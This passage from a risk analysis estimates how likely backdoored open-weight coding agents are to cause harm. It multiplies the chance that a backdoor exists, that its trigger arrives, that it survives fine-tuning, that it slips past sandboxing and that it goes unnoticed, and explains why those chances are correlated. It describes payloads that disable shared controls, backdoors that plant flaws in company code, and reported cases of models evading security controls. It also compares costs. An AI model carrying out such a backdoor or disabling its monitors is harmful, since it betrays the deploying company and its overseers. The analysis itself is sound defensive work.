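| Link in the chain | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Harm per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor exists | 1% | 0.1% (a trusted model instead) | 16 |
| The trigger arrives during the year | 20% | 10% (less outside input, no customer names) | 81 |
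| The payload survives retraining | 100% | 90% (fine-tuning) | 146 |
| Permissions allow the harm | 90% | 5% (sandbox, no secrets) | 9 |
| Nobody notices in time | 90% | 60% (logs and alerts) | 108 |

With no safeguards, the figure is 162 per 100,000, or about one in 620. Limiting permissions cuts it to 9 per 100,000. The other three safeguards that don't require changing the model are much weaker. Fine-tuning barely helps, because the agent can encounter the trigger many times in a year. Using all four safeguards with the same model cuts the figure to just under 3.

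The first two inputs are the most uncertain. Nobody has data on how often developers plant backdoors, and the chance that a trigger arrives depends on the trigger. A date trigger would almost certainly arrive, while one aimed at a single ministry might never reach anyone else. Raising the chance that a backdoor exists from 1% to 10% multiplies every figure by ten except the trusted model's, if its own chance stays at 0.1%, but doesn't change the order of the four safeguards.

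The 5% estimate for limiting permissions could also be too optimistic, since a developer can choose a payload that common sandboxes allow. Limiting permissions is still the best of the four if fewer than 45% of harmful payloads get through, and it beats switching to the trusted model if fewer than 9% do.

Limiting the agent's permissions doesn't help against a backdoor that plants a flaw in the company's code, because writing code is the agent's job. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance that such a backdoor exists and a 20% chance that its trigger arrives. If the model isn't retrained and review misses 92% of such flaws, as in the earlier staffing example, a flaw would ship in 184 of 100,000 deployments a year. An attacker would still have to exploit the flaw. But once the company has limited the agent's permissions, the payload is about 20 times as likely to get through in the code as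 through the agent's actions.

### Why the factors can't simply be multiplied

The formula is correct if each factor is the chance of its step given all the earlier ones. In practice people estimate each factor separately, often from different experiments, which can make the product far too low.

One reason is that a skilled attacker beats several safeguards at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of backdoors come from careless attackers and 20% from prepared ones:

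| Chance that the backdoor | Careless attacker | Prepared attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives retraining | 20% | 100% | 36% |
| Passes a scan | 10% | 100% | 28% |
| Goes unnoticed | 20% | 90% | 34% |

Multiplying the averages gives 3.4%. But the prepared attacker gets through all three 90% of the time and the careless one 0.4% of the time, so the true average is about 18%, more than five times higher. The prepared column is the relevant one for a backdoor planted by the developer of a leading model.

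Safeguards can also share a weakness. Suppose a command list, a network block and an alert system each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose all three run on the agent's machine, and in 2% of cases the payload gains administrator rights and switches them all off. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but all three now fail together in just over 2% of cases, about 20 times as often. Moving the network block and the alert system to separate equipment removes much of that shared weakness and may do more good than adding a fourth control to the same machine.

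Everyone who uses the same weights also shares the same backdoor risk. If a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, a company running 50 agents on it has a 1% chance that all 50 have the backdoor and a 99% chance that none do. Using models of different lineages would make a simultaneous failure less likely, but it would increase the chance that at least one model has a backdoor.

An estimate can also go out of date in a day. If someone publishes a working trigger, the chance that a backdoor exists goes to 100%, and the chance that the trigger arrives could approach that. For an agent protected only by limited permissions, the yearly risk would rise from 9 in 100,000 to about 4.5%, a 500-fold increase. The organization would need to switch to its second model that day.

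### What the safeguards cost next to a trusted model

Lower cost is the main reason to take on this work. The financial company Revolut says it cut coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. It's unclear whether that figure includes the cost of extra security.

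A careful company would need the sandbox, the code review and the logs even with a trusted model, so these safeguards are not an extra cost of using an untrusted one. Trusted models also write insecure code and can follow instructions hidden in a web page. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their own models got past security controls and attacked outside websites.

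Suppose the extra costs of an untrusted model are an isolated server, at the $11,680 a month that Thomas calculated, and one security engineer at $200,000 a year. That comes to about $340,000. If a company's yearly bill for a trusted model is *C* and the open-weight model costs a tenth as much, the two options cost the same when

*C* = 0.1*C* + $340,000

which gives about $378,000. A company that spends $1 million a year on a trusted model would save $560,000 by switching, and one that spends $200,000 would lose $160,000. The sum probably overstates the cost of switching, since Revolut's 10% may already include the computers that run the model.

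Closed models are getting cheaper too. *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*, by Bergen and Mackenzie, reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said Claude Opus 5.5 is 40% cheaper than a prior version. With a trusted bill that much lower and the same open-weight costs, the company would save money by switching only if its old bill exceeded $680,000. Princen sells Claude, and his claim that open models carry more risk "by definition" is an opinion offered without evidence. His argument that more capable models are worth their price is harder to dismiss. If a weaker model wasted 1% of the time of 500 programmers paid $150,000 a year each, the company would lose $750,000 a year.

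The comparison should also include the remaining risk. Cooley warns that a company hosting its own model may have no provider to compensate it for harmful output, so this estimate assumes that the company bears the whole loss. If a planted flaw in its code would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $92,000 a year, based on the earlier figure of 184 in 100,000. A trusted model with a tenth of the chance of a backdoor would have an expected loss of $9,200 a year. The difference of about $83,000 is small beside the $560,000 saving at a company that spends $1 million a year. The difference would use up the whole saving if the foreign model's chance of having a backdoor were about 7% instead of 1% and the trusted model's chance were still a tenth of that.
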